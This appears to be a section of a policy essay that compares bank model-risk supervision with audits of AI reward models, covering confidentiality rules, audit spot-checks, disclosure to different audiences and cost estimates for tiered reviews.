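American bank regulators get sensitive information partly because they rarely publish it. Examination reports, ratings and related letters are *confidential supervisory information*. They belong to the agency even when the bank has a copy, and the bank generally may not publish them. The Freedom of Information Act exempts examination material. A bank can also give its regulator legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, so its lawyers have less reason to object.

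These rules can hinder the banks themselves. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, asked for banks to be allowed to share supervisory information with outside suppliers whose help they need to answer examiners. An AI developer would have the same problem if an official found a fault in a reward model that another company had built.

Under the bank rules, the public also learns very little. Outsiders know how JPMorgan's reviewers approved a faulty model because a Senate subcommittee published the bank's emails, not because examiners published their findings. If AI regulators copied the bank rules completely, they might get franker answers from developers, but outsiders couldn't tell whether regulators had acted on those answers. A better compromise would be to keep the underlying material secret but publish the findings in enough detail to show how serious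 they were.

### Showing evidence without handing it over

A *reading room* lets auditors examine files on the company's own machines without taking copies. It works well for labelling instructions and marking guides, which a person can read in a day. It is much worse for checking 600,000 human choices, unless auditors can also run their own software there. In trade secret cases, a judge can similarly let only a few named people see documents, and can publish a version of the judgment without the secrets.

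Auditors also remember what they read, and one who studies one company's reward signals in May could be reviewing a competitor's in September. The first company could sue over a leak, but such cases are hard to win. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI failed even to plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used secrets from former xAI employees. A waiting period before an auditor works on a direct rival's equivalent system would reduce this risk but worsen the shortage of specialists.

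For many tests, the company can run the reward model on the auditor's inputs:

1. The auditor computes the hash of the reward model's file and compares it with the hash in the training log.
2. The auditor sends 4,000 pairs of answers.
3. The company scores them and returns the results.
4. The auditor picks 60 pairs at random and watches the company score them again with the same file.

If the company had altered 5% of the results, this last step would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one change (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The method depends on an honest training log. The auditor also needs new test pairs each time, because the company sees the pairs and could train its next version to pass them.

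This arrangement also limits copying. A rival with unlimited access to scores could use the reward model to label its own answers and save most of the cost of hiring people to do it. The 4,000 test pairs are less than 1% of the number of choices the company paid for.

Redacted reports, such as METR's report on Anthropic, let the public see some of an auditor's reasoning, but readers cannot judge what is missing. The company should redact prompts, weights and thresholds in preference to conclusions. The auditor should be free to state how many findings the redactions affect and whether the omissions make the company look safer than it is.

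A *published summary* is shorter and easier to agree on, but it can become so vague that it is useless. "Independent reviewers assessed our reward model" is compatible with any result. An invented summary for version 4.2 could say much more without helping a rival:

"Outside reviewers tested this reward model on 4,000 pairs of answers before training. It scored long answers too high and honest expressions of doubt too low. We fixed the first problem and retested it with the chatbot. We have not yet fixed the second, but we will before the next version."

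### One reward model, four audiences

Applied to version 4.2, these arrangements might give each audience the following:

| Information | Public | Business customer | Auditor under contract | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and last validation date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test results | Short summary | Size of each known bias, and notice of major changes | Full results | Full results on request |
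| Labelling instructions | General principles | General principles | Full text in a reading room | Full text if needed |
| Human choices | Approximate number and source | Approximate number, source and languages | Random sample, and statistics on all of them | Sample if needed |
| Weight of each reward signal | No | No | Yes | Yes, if relevant to the inquiry |
| Scores for new answers | No | No | Yes, with a limit and a log | Through its own staff or an appointed auditor |
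| The model file | No | No | On company machines, to find the cause of a fault | On company machines, if other tests are not enough |

The business customer's column lists more than most developers now provide. For example, the company could give the firm that builds a hiring tool on its chatbot a one-sentence warning that the reward model favours confident answers.

### What banks say about the burden

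Reviews cost money even for a company with nothing to hide. The most detailed recent complaints are in the Consumer Bankers Association's letter of October 2025. The association was responding to a White House request to identify rules that hold back AI, so it had a strong incentive to stress the problems.

The association called independent review "increasingly burdensome" as banks use more models, especially for simple or low-stakes models. It also complained that examiners applied the guidance inconsistently, and that paperwork delayed even the lowest-risk AI tools while nonbank competitors faced less scrutiny. Small banks struggled to get information from large AI suppliers. Still, the association thought the old guidance had the right foundations and wanted clarifications rather than an overhaul.

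Less than six months later, the regulators replaced the guidance. The OCC attributed the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. It said a practice that works for one bank may not suit another with different risks, and that the guidance should be most useful for models behind a bank's significant activities.

These are good arguments for ranking models and spending less time on the minor ones, but not for sparing a bank from criticism if it ignores the guidance altogether. The association had not asked for that in its main proposals on model risk. It had asked regulators to exempt certain forms of AI, but it also said the principles should apply to banks' use of AI.

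### A yearly budget for ten systems

Banks rarely publish how many validators they employ or how many hours a validation takes, so there is no reliable figure to use from banking. Official estimates don't help much either. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these come to 5% to 9% of the system's value, but the estimate came before the rules for general-purpose models and concerned much simpler products. There seems to be no official estimate for Canada's E-23.

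An invented budget can at least show which choices matter. It uses the ten systems ranked earlier, with four in tier 1, five in tier 2 and one in tier 3, and makes these assumptions:

- One week of a reviewer's time costs $10,000, including salary, benefits and equipment.
- A full review takes two people three weeks, with $50,000 of computing and $20,000 for labellers and subject experts. The total is $130,000.
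- A tier 2 review takes one person a week, with $5,000 of computing, for a total of $15,000.
- A tier 3 check takes a day and costs $2,000.
- Every system changes enough to need a new review each quarter.
- Outsiders repeat one full review in ten, rounded up, at $160,000 each.
- One engineer maintains the inventory and automatic checks, for $460,000 a year.

| Yearly cost | Full review of everything | Review by tier |
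|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | $5,200,000 (40 reviews) | $2,080,000 (16 reviews) |
| Tier 2 reviews | – | $300,000 (20 reviews) |
| Tier 3 checks | – | $8,000 (4 checks) |
| Outside reviews | $640,000 (4 reviews) | $320,000 (2 reviews) |
| Inventory and automatic checks | $460,000 | $460,000 |
| Total | $6,300,000 | $3,168,000 |

Ranking saves only half because most of these ten systems are important. Suppose a larger developer has 200 systems, with 20 in tier 1, 80 in tier 2 and 100 in tier 3, and five engineers to maintain the inventory. At the same prices, reviewing every system fully would cost about $119 million a year, while reviewing them by tier would cost about $20 million. The number of in-house reviewers would fall from about 104 to 19, which may matter more than the money because so few people can do the work.

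The cost also depends on how often the company repeats the review. If it replaces its reward model every six weeks and fully reviews each version, it will do about nine reviews a year instead of four, at an extra cost of $650,000. It can avoid much of that cost by fully reviewing only the versions that rank many of its stored pairs differently.

### Beside the cost of training

If the ten-system company spends $300 million a year on training, review by tier adds about 1% to that cost, and full review of every system adds about 2%. If the larger developer spends $2 billion, the figures are about 1% and 6%. These numbers are rough, but even if each review cost three times as much, review by tier would add only about 3%.

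The reviews could also pay for themselves. A bad filter could force the company to repeat a $100 million training run, and preventing one such repeat about every 30 years would cover the tiered budget. But most faults would cost far less to repair, and nobody knows how many the reviewers would catch.

Delay could easily cost more than the reviews. If the company's chips cost $1 million a day and sit idle during a three-week review, the delay costs $21 million, more than six times the yearly tiered budget. This cost is the strongest part of the banks' complaint. The company can avoid most of it by reviewing the reward model while the main model is still training on web text, and by using the chips for other work if a repair takes longer than expected. It will still sometimes have to choose between a late launch and an unfinished review, as JPMorgan did.

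### Small developers and borrowed reward models

A start-up that spends $2 million on training cannot pay $3 million for reviews, but it also has far fewer systems to check. Suppose it adapts an open-weight model using another developer's reward model, judge and safety classifier. Reviewing each of these three systems with two weeks of one person's time and $5,000 of computing would cost a total of $75,000 a year, just under 4% of its training budget.

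Getting information is harder, because the start-up may not know who made the human choices behind the reward model or what instructions they followed, and a large supplier has little reason to answer a small customer's questions. The Consumer Bankers Association described the same imbalance between small banks and AI companies. It asked regulators to use their existing powers to directly examine suppliers that refuse to provide what banks need, and to have faults fixed at the supplier so that everyone benefits.

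AI developers could share the work in a similar way. A reward model's supplier would pay for one thorough validation and give every customer the results, the known limits and notice of new versions. If the model had 500 customers, a $130,000 review would come to $260 per customer. Customers and researchers can also test openly published reward models themselves, as Fein and colleagues did when they found biases in five. Publishing a model gives up secrecy and lets anyone search for answers that fool it, so publication suits a general-purpose reward model better than a safety classifier that has to resist attackers.

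The supplier cannot test the reward model with every customer's main model, so even with a shared validation, the start-up still has to pay for a short training run with its own model.
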